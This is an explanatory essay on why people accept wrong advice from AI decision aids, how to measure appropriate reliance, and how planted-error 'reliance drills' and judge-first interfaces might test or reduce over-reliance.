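# Fault injection and justification before advice in the design of AI decision aids

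## Why people accept wrong AI advice

A decision aid is a system that gives advice on a case which a person then decides. For example, some software suggests how a radiologist should rate a scan or what grade a teacher should give. In experiments, people miss many of the mistakes such systems make, although the usual reassurance is that the human making the final decision will catch them. Designers can respond by planting deliberate errors in the AI's output to see whether users notice, or by having users record and justify their own judgement before the AI's answer appears. Whether either response can work depends on why people accept wrong advice.

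Wrong suggestions that appear to come from an AI can mislead even very experienced radiologists, though less often than inexperienced ones. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, recounts an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assign each of 50 mammograms a BI-RADS category, a standard code for how suspicious the image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested category. The radiologists believed a newly developed AI product had made the suggestions, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system some credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The figures were 81.3% and 24.8% for moderately experienced radiologists, and 82.3% and 45.5% for very experienced ones.

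Over-reliance means following AI advice on a case the person would have decided better alone. For example, a radiologist over-relies when she follows a wrong suggestion on a mammogram that she would have rated correctly by herself. She would misread some mammograms with or without the AI, so measuring over-reliance requires an unaided baseline, meaning how well the same people decide the same kind of case without the AI. The mammogram figures compare cases with right advice to cases with wrong advice, so they do not show how many of the mistakes the radiologists would have made anyway. A simulated diagnostic study of 223 healthcare professionals comes closer to measuring over-reliance. The review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that wrong AI recommendations in that study pushed diagnostic accuracy significantly below baseline, while correct ones made an accurate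 decision ten times as probable (presumably this means the odds, since a tenfold rise in probability would need a baseline of 10% or less).

People also reject correct AI advice that would have improved their decisions, which is called under-reliance. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that showing them the predictions did not improve their performance on average. A design that only makes people more suspicious of the AI could therefore easily make their decisions worse.

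### Acting on wrong advice, and failing to look

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence or one's own judgement. A radiologist shows this bias if the software marks a harmless shadow as a tumour and she agrees, although the image contains evidence against it. Complacency is the failure to keep looking because the machine normally works. The radiologist is complacent if the software misses a tumour and she skims the image because no mark has appeared.

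Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, designed an experiment around the difference between automation bias and complacency. They examined the first failure after a long run of correct automation, comparing incorrect advice, which triggers automation bias, with missing advice, which exposes complacency. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* instead puts both under automation bias and distinguishes commission errors (following wrong advice despite contradictory information) from omission errors (failing to act because the AI gave no prompt). Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap and that attention is central to both. They found that complacency appears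 when people have several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention.

A designer who plants only wrong suggestions in a test will learn how users treat them, but very little about whether users would notice a finding that the AI left out.

Both problems predate AI. Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, where the pilot's job had shifted from flying the aircraft to watching a system fly it. The classic statement of the difficulty comes from process control, the running of chemical plants and power stations. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation leaves the operator with whatever the designer could not automate, which usually includes monitoring the automation. Bainbridge called this monitoring "an impossible task". The company installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator.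 It works faster than she can follow and takes more into account, so she cannot check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. If the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear on what grounds she should overrule it.

The same difficulty arises with any decision aid that is more accurate than its user. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right, and more often it is the aid. Deferring to the aid is therefore sensible on average, but the user needs some way to recognise when the aid is wrong.

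### Why checking lapses

Errors in a good system are rare, and people are bad at watching for rare events. Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments by Mackworth, wrote that after about half an hour even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where very little happens. She concluded that an automatic alarm has to do the monitoring, and then asked who would notice when the alarm stopped working. Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in both novices and experts and concluded that simple practice cannot overcome it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

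Checking also takes effort. If a decision aid errs on one case in fifty and a proper check takes two minutes, a user who checks everything needs 100 minutes to find each error, assuming the check never fails. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) gives a general account of this trade-off. A person can rely on an AI's answer with almost no effort, or engage with the task by solving it alone or verifying the answer. Engaging takes time and thought but gives a better chance of being right. People weigh the effort against the benefits, mostly without noticing, and choose the strategy that seems most worthwhile. On this account, over-reliance is a choice that depends on circumstances rather than a fixed defect of the mind.

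Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the account in five studies with 731 online workers, who chose which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilots. The researchers counted every acceptance of a wrong suggestion as over-reliance. When the workers saw only the suggestion, over-reliance rose as the mazes got harder and checking took more work. It fell when the researchers paid more for correct answers. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) likewise reports that people in an online fact-checking experiment put in less effort when the AI's prediction was confident, although they gave the predictions too little weight overall.

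Seeing an answer first also shifts people's later judgements towards it, an effect psychologists call anchoring. A radiologist who sees a suggested category before studying the image may check only whether the suggestion is reasonable, rather than work out what the image shows, and many wrong suggestions are reasonable. Something similar may happen to fingerprint examiners who work from a computer's ranked list of candidates. According to Pearson, Dror and colleagues, in *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), examiners declare too many false matches at the top of the list and miss too many true ones further down.

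Anchoring and the cost-benefit account point to different remedies. If people skip checks because checking takes too much effort, the designer should make checking easier or mistakes more consequential. But if anchoring has already biased the user's judgement by the time she starts to check, extra effort comes too late, and the designer has to hold the answer back. Both explanations could be true.

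### Wrong grades from a colleague or an AI

In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested whether people respond differently to wrong advice from an AI system than from a person. They ran a preregistered randomised experiment with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw one piece of student work from their own subject, already graded 5 out of 10. A checklist marked each of the five parts of the answer as correct or incorrect, so the fair grade was easy to work out. In the harsh version, four parts were correct and the work deserved an 8; in the lenient version, one part was correct and it deserved a 2. The researchers told half of the teachers that a colleague had given the 5 and the other half that an AI system had. The teachers then entered the grade they thought right, and the researchers measured its distance from the fair grade.

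When the grade was too harsh, teachers corrected it less if they thought it came from an AI rather than a colleague. The average distance from the fair grade was about 1.59 points with the AI label and 1.39 with the colleague label, a difference of 0.20 points, or about 14%. Goulas and colleagues report a 22% larger gap, based on a regression with controls that estimates the difference at 0.30 points. When the grade was too lenient, the label made no statistically significant difference.

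This effect is real but modest on a ten-point scale, and the size of teachers' errors when the suggested grade was labeled as a colleague's may be more striking. A teacher who left the 5 unchanged would be 3 points off. With the colleague label and the answer key in view, teachers were still off by an average of 1.39 points in the harsh version and about 1.9 in the lenient one. Anchoring on the suggested grade would explain much of that error, and Goulas and colleagues do find strong anchoring in their data. But no group graded the work without a suggested grade, so it is unclear how much of the error comes from anchoring and how much from teachers disagreeing with the benchmark.

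The AI label made a clear difference among teachers under 51, those with a master's degree or doctorate, humanities teachers, and those who rated themselves as good with technology. Among older teachers, those with only a bachelor's degree, science teachers, and those less confident with technology, the difference was small and indistinguishable from zero. In Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, a news article on the study, Megalokonomou says that the people who push AI forward in schools "may be the least likely to catch its errors". This goes slightly beyond the data, because the subgroup figures show whose grading changed most with the label, not who corrected least overall. The paper also warns that some of the confidence intervals overlap.

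Goulas and colleagues suggest that the effect appeared with harsh grades and not lenient ones because people read strictness as a sign of competence. In their analysis, teachers' ratings of the grader's ability account for roughly 73% of the effect in the harsh version. There is some reason to doubt this explanation, because the teachers gave those ratings after they had graded. They also rated the AI's ability below the colleague's on average, even in the harsh version, which fits awkwardly with the idea that the AI's perceived competence persuaded them.

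Pearson and colleagues found a smaller difference between human and AI advice. They asked 295 people to judge whether 80 faces were real or synthetic, and gave them guidance that was labelled as human or AI and was right half the time. People's answers agreed with the guidance about equally often under both labels (48.4 faces out of 80 for AI, 46.9 for human). But among those who saw the AI label, people with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from synthetic ones. Together with the Greek results, this suggests that much of the influence of advice comes from being given any answer at all, and that the AI label adds to that influence for some people and some kinds of error.

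### Why explanations have not solved it

Most experiments have found that having the AI explain itself does not reduce over-reliance, even though explanations are meant to help users see when its reasoning goes wrong. The mere presence of an explanation can even raise trust in a wrong answer.

Vasconcelos and colleagues think the explanations in earlier experiments failed to stop people from accepting wrong answers because checking them was as much work as doing the task. In one experiment, people answered questions about a passage, and reading the AI's explanation took about as much effort as reading the passage. In another, they estimated the calories in a meal from a photograph, and the explanation listed ingredients whose calories were just as hard to estimate.

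The maze studies varied the effort needed to check the AI's advice. Some workers saw the AI's route drawn on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. The drawn route made no difference to over-reliance on small and medium mazes, although the researchers had predicted that it would help on the medium ones. It reduced over-reliance on the largest mazes, which were 50-by-50 grids. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023) recounts that written turn-by-turn directions did not help at any level of difficulty, because following them was as hard as solving the maze. A route that changed colour after it crossed a wall helped most.

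So explanations can work when the task is hard but checking is easy. However, the researchers built the maze explanations so that every wrong answer came with a visible mistake. An AI that misreads a mammogram may give a plausible explanation with no mistake the user can see. Many decisions offer no easy check, but where a designer can provide one, such as a link to the exact line in a patient's record that the advice depends on, the maze results are a good reason to do so.

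### Two interventions

Fault injection means deliberately putting a mistake, called a planted error, into the AI's output to see whether the user catches it. It is mainly useful as a test, because whoever planted the error knows where it is and can count how many users reject it. In ordinary work, nobody may know which of the AI's answers were wrong. An organisation can plant errors during daily work or in an organised exercise called a reliance drill. Planted errors may also train people, since users who expect errors have more reason to look for them. Bainbridge doubted this four decades ago. She wrote that people often propose artificially raising the rate of events to keep operators alert, but that operators will stop trusting the computer if it is made to fail more often. She cited a study by Ephrath in which performance was worse with a computer's help, because the operators made the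 decisions anyway and checking the computer only added to their work.

In judge-first design, the interface shows the AI's answer only after the user has recorded one. Designers can combine this with a justification prompt, which asks the user to give reasons for the judgement. Both are cognitive forcing functions, features that interrupt quick acceptance so that the user has to think about the case. The user forms a view before seeing an AI answer that could anchor it, and because she has already done the work, accepting the AI's answer unread saves her little effort. These features add time to every case, including the many where the AI was right. Users can also record an answer without thinking carefully about it. Plant managers used to make operators keep a log so that they would pay attention to the instruments, but Bainbridge observed that people can write down numbers without noticing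 what they are.

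## Measuring whether people rely on the AI well

The easiest way to measure reliance is to count how often people end up with the same answer as the AI, but this count is a poor guide to whether they rely on it well. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ten yes-or-no decisions with an AI that is right on seven. A user who accepts seven of its recommendations agrees with it 70% of the time, whichever seven she accepts. If she accepts the seven right ones and rejects the three wrong ones, all ten of her decisions are correct. If she accepts the three wrong ones and four of the right ones, only four are correct.

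Overall accuracy is more informative, but it can hide opposite problems. With the same AI, one user accepts only three recommendations, all of them right, and rejects the other seven, of which three were wrong and four were right. Another user accepts nine, including all three wrong ones, and rejects one that was right. Both get six decisions out of ten correct. The first user should accept more advice and the second should check it more carefully, but a designer who knew only their accuracy could not tell which change each user needed.

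Accuracy can also rise without anyone getting better at spotting errors. If a user cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones and accepts half of them at random, about half of her decisions will be correct. If she accepts 90% at random and the AI is right 70% of the time, her accuracy rises to 66% (0.9 × 0.7 for the right recommendations she accepts, plus 0.1 × 0.3 for the wrong ones she rejects). Real users may not do much better than random acceptance. Schoeffer and colleagues looked again at a 2021 experiment by Liu and colleagues, in which people accepted about 86% of the recommendations of an AI that was right about 68% of the time. The participants' accuracy was 61.5%, while accepting 86% at random would have given about 63%.

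A study should therefore report results separately for cases where the AI is right and cases where it is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to the AI's advice made people respond correctly to it more often (following right advice or overriding wrong advice), by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations had no measurable effect on people's ability to tell right advice from wrong. When the AI was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference well within chance.

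### Starting from the user's own answer

To get an unaided baseline for each case, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, ask for an answer twice, once before the advice appears and once after it. For a decision with two options, the outcomes are:

| First answer | AI's answer | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Corrected by the AI |
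| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Kept against the AI |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance |
| Right | Right | Either | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Either | Not counted |

Schemmer and colleagues leave out the cases where the first answer matches the AI's, because nobody can observe whether the user then relied on the AI or on herself. They calculate two ratios from the rest. Relative AI reliance is the share of wrong first answers that the user corrects after right advice:

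relative AI reliance = corrected ÷ (corrected + under-reliance)

Relative self-reliance is the share of right first answers that she keeps against wrong advice:

relative self-reliance = kept ÷ (kept + over-reliance)

Suppose an assessor decides whether to pay 100 insurance claims. She gets 70 right by herself and the AI gets 80. Both are right on 58 claims and both are wrong on 8, which leaves 22 where only the AI is right and 12 where only she is. She switches to the AI's answer on 11 of the 22 and keeps her own on 9 of the 12. Her relative AI reliance is 0.50, her relative self-reliance is 0.75, and her final accuracy is 78%.

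The assessor passes up 11 chances to correct herself, yet her final answers agree with the AI's on exactly 80 claims, which might look like perfect reliance on an AI that is right 80% of the time. She also accepts 11 of the AI's 20 wrong answers, but only 3 of these are over-reliance, because she would have made the other 8 mistakes anyway. Another common measure is the share of disagreements in which the user moves to the AI's answer, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the switch fraction. Hers is 14 out of 34, or 41%. This measure leaves out the cases where her first answer already matched the AI's, but it still counts good and bad switches together.

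Schemmer and colleagues used their ratios in an experiment with 199 people, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the AI was right on half of them. When people saw only the AI's answer, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. Highlighting the words that had influenced the AI raised relative AI reliance to 38.9%, a borderline significant difference, and left relative self-reliance about the same at 69.5%. Average trust was about 4.4 on a seven-point scale in both groups, so trust questionnaires would not have shown the change in reliance.

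The self-reliance of 71.9% is doubtful evidence that people could recognise wrong advice, though Schemmer and colleagues interpret it that way. People switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time and to right advice 29.6% of the time, so they were almost equally reluctant to change their answers whether the advice was right or wrong. A high score on one ratio therefore means little without the other. With the highlighted words, people switched to wrong advice 30.5% of the time and to right advice 38.9% of the time, which is better evidence that they could tell the difference.

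The two ratios can also move in opposite directions. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations that only pointed to features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. Whether the gain outweighs the loss depends on how often each kind of disagreement occurs. For the insurance assessor, chances to gain from right advice outnumber chances to lose from wrong advice 22 to 12.

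The main difficulty with this method is that collecting a first answer turns the interface into a judge-first design. Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may anchor on their own first guess, and that in many real decisions people make no unaided judgement before seeing the AI's output. If the finished product will show the AI's answer immediately, a test that asks for a first answer tests a different product. The ratios also can't be used to compare a judge-first design with one that shows the answer at once, because measuring them would make both designs judge-first.

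Most of the evidence on these ratios and similar measures has this limitation. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 collected a first answer before showing the advice, while 4 showed the advice from the start (some did both). Twenty of the studies recruited novices, who may be easier to sway than people who do the task for a living.

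### Comparing with people who work unassisted

A designer can avoid asking people for a first answer by giving the same cases to a second group that never sees the AI. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) did this with 66 law students in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*. A default judgment is a ruling for the plaintiff when the defendant does not respond. Courts in Los Angeles review thousands of requests for them in debt-collection cases each year. After 80 minutes of training, each student checked 12 cases against seven legal requirements. A randomly chosen group saw recommendations from an assistant built on a language model, with quotes from the case file as evidence. These students were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement than the others and took about a quarter less time.

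Worledge and colleagues measured over-reliance by counting how often an assisted student accepted a wrong recommendation where an unassisted student had reviewed the same requirement correctly. This affected only a few cases for each requirement. Assisted students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they still tended to do somewhat worse than unassisted students when the recommendation was wrong. The gains from correct recommendations were larger than these losses.

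This method compares different people, so it is less precise than asking one person twice. An assisted student may have made a mistake that the unassisted student paired with her avoided for reasons unrelated to the AI. The totals for the two groups are therefore more trustworthy than the comparison within any single pair.

The court study also shows that accuracy can mislead when defects are rare. One requirement, chain of title, concerns whether the documents show who has owned the debt. Only 6 of the 204 reviews in each group involved a real defect of this kind. Unassisted students were 88% accurate on it and assisted students 93%, but a student who approved every case without reading it would have scored 97%. Worledge and colleagues therefore also report precision (the share of rejections that were justified) and recall (the share of defects that the students found). On chain of title,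 both groups found half of the defects. About one in five of the assisted students' rejections was justified, compared with one in eight for the unassisted students. These results are not very certain because each group had only six reviews with a real defect.

### Better detection or mere suspicion

If people start rejecting more wrong advice, they may have become better at recognising errors or may simply be rejecting more advice of every kind. Signal detection theory, which describes how people pick out a signal from noise, provides a way to tell these apart. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who have to notice inaccurate or unfair outputs. Here the signal is an error in the AI's advice. The calculation needs the catch rate and the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of right advice that the user rejects:

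sensitivity: d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

response bias: c = −½ × [z(catch rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Sensitivity is zero when the user rejects right and wrong advice equally often, and it grows as she gets better at telling them apart. Response bias is positive if she leans towards accepting advice and negative if she leans towards rejecting it. Some papers, including *Beyond AI advice* (2026), treat right advice as the signal, which reverses the sign of the bias but doesn't change sensitivity.

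Suppose users accept 60% of wrong advice and 90% of right advice, and a new interface cuts their acceptance of wrong advice to 45%. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice accepted | d′ | c | Accuracy if the AI is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old interface | 60% | 90% | 1.03 | 0.77 | 80.0% |
| New interface, users only more suspicious | 45% | 81.7% | 1.03 | 0.39 | 76.3% |
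| New interface, users better at detecting errors | 45% | 90% | 1.41 | 0.58 | 83.0% |

If a study reported only the fall in over-reliance, both versions of the new interface would look equally successful, even though users of one version lost nearly four points of accuracy.

The same split can apply to the decision itself, with the tumour or the legal defect as the signal instead of the AI's error. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses it to compare AI that recommends an answer with AI that helps people weigh hypotheses. It argues that two designs can lead to similar performance while shifting how much evidence people require before they decide. People who used the hypothesis-based AI required about as much evidence as they did without AI. A designer should state which kind of sensitivity a study measured, because someone can be good at finding tumours but bad at noticing when the software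 is wrong.

Both formulas break down when a user catches all of the errors or none, because z is then infinite. *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022) uses a standard correction that replaces a rate of 0 with 0.5/n and a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n, where n is the number of trials. With this correction, a user who catches four errors out of four gets a catch rate of 87.5%, while one who catches ten out of ten gets 95%. Individual sensitivity scores are therefore not very reliable if each person has seen only a handful of errors, which is one reason sample size matters so much in a trial.

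### The break-even sum

With two options, a decision is correct if the user accepts right advice or rejects wrong advice. So

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − w)

where p is the AI's accuracy, a is the share of right advice that the user accepts, and w is the share of wrong advice that she accepts. Take an AI that is right in 80% of cases and a design that cuts w from 60% to 45%. Wrong advice comes up in 20% of cases, so the design gains 0.20 × 15 = 3 points of accuracy. Right advice comes up in 80% of cases, so each point by which a falls costs 0.8 points. The design raises accuracy only if acceptance of right advice falls by less than 3 ÷ 0.8 = 3.75 points.

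If the AI is right in 95% of cases, the gain shrinks to 0.05 × 15 = 0.75 points and the limit to 0.75 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.8 points. Users who rejected one more right recommendation in every hundred would lose more accuracy than they gained. As AI systems improve, it becomes harder to raise overall accuracy by making people more careful. *Beyond AI advice* reaches a similar conclusion with a signal-detection model. Having no bias towards accepting or rejecting advice works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate, while a bias towards accepting it helps when the AI is more accurate.

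These limits can change for two reasons. First, some mistakes are worse than others. Accepting a wrong drug dose may injure a patient, while rejecting a right one may only lead to a phone call to the pharmacist. If accepting wrong advice is five times as bad as rejecting right advice, the limit for the 95% AI rises from 0.8 to about 3.9 points. Second, many decisions have more than two options, so a teacher who rejects a wrong grade may replace it with another wrong one. If users find the right answer only half the time after rejecting a wrong one, the limit for the 80% AI falls from 3.75 to about 1.9 points.

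Measuring how well people rely on an AI is even harder when its output is open-ended. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that a language model's answer can be partly right or a matter of opinion, so it may not be possible to score it cleanly as right or wrong. The court assistant avoided this problem by breaking each case into narrow questions answered "satisfied" or "not satisfied". That approach probably works for checklists but much less well for advice on, say, how to run a negotiation.

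### The team against the better of the two

A natural test is whether a person and an AI together do better than the better of the two alone, since an organisation could let either decide alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference measured in standard deviations) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23). For decision tasks, in which people choose from a fixed set of options, the second figure was −0.27.

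People working with the AI did better than either alone when people were the stronger of the two (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with a set of experiments that used the same interface for different tasks. On bird photographs, people alone were 81% accurate, the AI 73% and the combination 90%. On fake hotel reviews, people alone were 55% accurate, the AI 73% and the combination 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust themselves.

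Newer AI has not changed the overall pattern. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction, with only small checks by the researchers, so the analysis probably contains some errors.

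The 2026 analysis also found larger gains over people alone when the AI gave explanations, whereas the 2024 analysis found no significant effect. The comparison is across different experiments, so the explanations may not have caused the larger gains. Even if they did, this would not show that explanations help people spot the AI's errors, because people can become more accurate than they are alone just by accepting more advice from a good AI.

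In a two-option decision, a user who accepts every recommendation is exactly as accurate as the AI. Each wrong recommendation she rejects adds a correct decision, and each right one she rejects removes one. So if the user and AI together are less accurate than the AI alone, the user must be rejecting right advice more often than wrong advice. With the fake hotel reviews, the difference was four percentage points. Schoeffer and colleagues also show that if an AI is right 90% of the time, a user who accepts fewer than 80% of its recommendations cannot match its accuracy, however good her judgement. When a team falls short of its AI, reducing under-reliance would often improve accuracy more than reducing over-reliance.

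Some human-AI teams do outperform both the person and the AI working alone. In the court study, assisted students were more accurate than both the unassisted students and the assistant alone on six of the seven requirements. Their lead over the assistant was only one to three percentage points, and Worledge and colleagues did not show that it was statistically significant.

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026) argue in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* that outperforming both the person alone and the AI alone should not be the only standard for a team. An unskilled person and an inaccurate AI can meet it by performing slightly less badly together, and it does not account for the size of the gain or the time and effort it took. The law also does not allow an AI to make some decisions alone, and for those the comparison with unaided people matters more.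 It therefore makes sense to report the accuracy of the person, the AI and the team side by side, along with the time each decision took. These measurements require knowing the right answer to every case. In daily work, an organisation may have to plant errors and use them to estimate how many real ones its staff miss.

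## Planting errors in the AI's output

Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, set out a procedure for planting errors in the AI output that people in an organisation use. A user passes the drill if she rejects the error. If she accepts it, the investigators running the drill flag her as possibly over-reliant. Hunter and colleagues compare the drill to the fake phishing emails that companies send to their own employees.

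### The steps of a reliance drill

Investigators first choose which error to plant. How serious it must be depends on how well people do the task without the AI. If people working alone would almost always get the task right, and a small slip would ruin the result, a small planted error is enough, because anyone who accepts it has done worse than they would have alone. If speed also matters, accepting a slightly wrong answer now may be more sensible than waiting an hour for a correct one. Managers then have to decide how bad an answer must be before following it is worse than working without the AI. When nobody can set that threshold in advance, Hunter and colleagues suggest planting errors ranging from minor to obvious and asking whether the organisation can tolerate the ones that people miss.

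The investigators also need the baseline to interpret failures, since some people would have made the same mistake without the AI. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI models that write and test software, recommends regularly measuring how many planted faults reviewers catch without help, to check that they can still do the task.

The next step is to assess the risk of a drill. Unannounced errors during normal work show most accurately how people behave, but an error in a separate test environment cannot hurt anyone. Hunter and colleagues would choose between the two based on how confident the investigators are that they can stop a drill before it does serious harm. Investigators should be less confident when decisions are urgent, open-ended or irreversible, or when few other safeguards exist. Hunter and colleagues would never run a drill on a live nuclear command and control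 system.

After the drill, the investigators check whether anyone followed the planted error, then repair any damage. They also look for slower effects, since staff may become anxious about being tricked, reject too much good advice, or switch to AI tools that the organisation does not monitor. A debriefing on the purpose of the drill is meant to prevent these reactions. Staff who miss a planted error get a warning at first, then a course on techniques such as checklists if they keep missing errors. If many people miss the error, the organisation may need to add safeguards to the work itself or, in an extreme case, stop using the AI.

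Hunter and colleagues illustrate the procedure with doctors who use a language model to draft replies to patients' emails. In a drill, which would occur about once in every thousand emails, the model would put a small but medically important mistake into its draft. The email system would block the doctor from sending anything during the drill, and she could suspend drills if a patient needed an urgent reply. If she tried to send the draft with the mistake in it, the investigators would tell her about it immediately. The debriefing would remind her that the AI can also notice illnesses that a doctor overlooks.

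Planting one error per thousand email drafts is safe but slow. A doctor who handles 50 drafts a day would see one planted error every 20 working days and would need 400 working days to see 20. Twenty such doctors would together see 20 planted errors in 20 working days, so the method can measure a department much sooner than it can measure one doctor.

The investigators must also carefully define what counts as catching the error. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in live pilots nearly all AI-drafted replies needed editing before a clinician could send them. Because a doctor might soften the tone of a draft but leave the wrong dose in place, an error counts as caught only if the false statement is gone from the version she tries to send.

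Hunter and colleagues propose this method but do not test it. They sketch a trial in which at least about 150 medical students would answer 50 to 100 hard multiple-choice questions in an hour. One group would work without AI, another would work with it, and a further group would have the same AI with one or two planted errors, plus feedback on whether they caught them. If this group scored worse overall than the group with ordinary AI help, the drill might have made people too suspicious. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the science, mentions only that "some have suggested" reliance drills for monitoring over-reliance. Most advice on how to design these drills therefore rests on experiments with related methods and on ordinary reasoning.

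### Which kind of error to plant

Different planted errors test different habits. The examples below are for software that helps a radiologist read scans.

| Planted error | Example | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice | The software rates a suspicious mass as harmless | Whether she overrules a stated answer |
| Missing advice | The software lists two of the three abnormalities | Whether she keeps looking for what it left out |
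| False alarm | The software marks a spot on a healthy scan | Whether she dismisses a needless warning |
| Cue in the wrong place | The software marks a harmless spot, and a tumour lies elsewhere | Whether she goes on searching after checking the mark |

In written output, an investigator can simulate wrong advice by altering a statement and missing advice by deleting one. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) used both methods to test AI reviewers, planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. One deletion removed the sentence explaining how a study's researchers had calculated their main measure.

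An aid seems to do more damage when it gives wrong advice than when it stops giving advice. In the first-failure experiment by Wickens and colleagues, people used an aid to diagnose problems in a simulated process-control system. Wrong advice and missing advice both made them slower and less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

Omissions still matter. When an aid gives no advice at all, the user can presumably see that it has stopped working, but people may miss a single finding left out of a list far more often because the list looks complete.

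*Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems* (Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues, 2025) compared false alarms with cues in the wrong place. The researchers recruited 112 professional screeners at an international airport and analysed the results of 99. The screeners had 15 seconds to check each X-ray image for bombs, guns and knives. A simulated aid drew a red frame around anything that might be explosive. It correctly marked 48 of the 64 bombs and raised 32 wrong alarms, which the researchers distributed differently in three groups. In one group, all 32 appeared on harmless bags. In another, all 32 appeared on bags with a gun or knife outside the frame. The third group saw 16 of each.

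Screeners who saw some frames pointing to the wrong part of the bag missed about 8 percentage points more of the knives than those who saw only false alarms on harmless bags. The effect on guns, which are easier to see, was smaller and less consistent. All three groups found between 90% and 93% of the bombs. They did not differ significantly in speed, in how often they stopped harmless bags or in how much they said they trusted the aid, so an organisation that tracked only these measures and bomb detection would have missed the problem.

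The aid looked only for explosives, so its frames contained no information about knives. Huegli and colleagues suggest that some screeners may have checked the frame and then stopped searching. A hospital could test for the same habit by planting a mark on a harmless spot in an archived scan that has a tumour elsewhere.

The group with both kinds of wrong alarm did about as badly on knives as the group with only misplaced frames, although it saw half as many misplaced frames. Huegli and colleagues think that screeners who saw only misplaced frames may have learned that a wrong alarm meant a weapon was somewhere else in the bag. Users could learn a similar shortcut in any drill where the planted errors are all of one kind, so investigators should mix the kinds.

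Investigators should also plant errors where users look least. ICO's *meaningful human involvement*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, describes a recruiting manager whose software scores candidates red, amber or green. The manager studies the green candidates but only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. To expose this problem, investigators would have to give a red score to a strong candidate, whom they should invent so that no real applicant loses a job. If they gave weak candidates green scores instead, the manager would probably catch the errors and look careful.

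### Making good errors

A planted error reveals very little if everybody notices it or if no competent person could. Designers may also misjudge which errors are hard to detect. *The Kitchen Loop* (2026) describes a software system that develops its own code, whose designers tested automatic checkers with three grades of false signals. The checkers caught all the obvious fabrications, a third of the signals that were stale or came from a poor source, and two thirds of those that combined real data with a false conclusion, even though the designers had put this last kind in the most adversarial grade. Each grade had only five or six signals, and people may not find the same errors hard as the checkers did, but the result is a good reason to try the errors on a few users before the drill begins.

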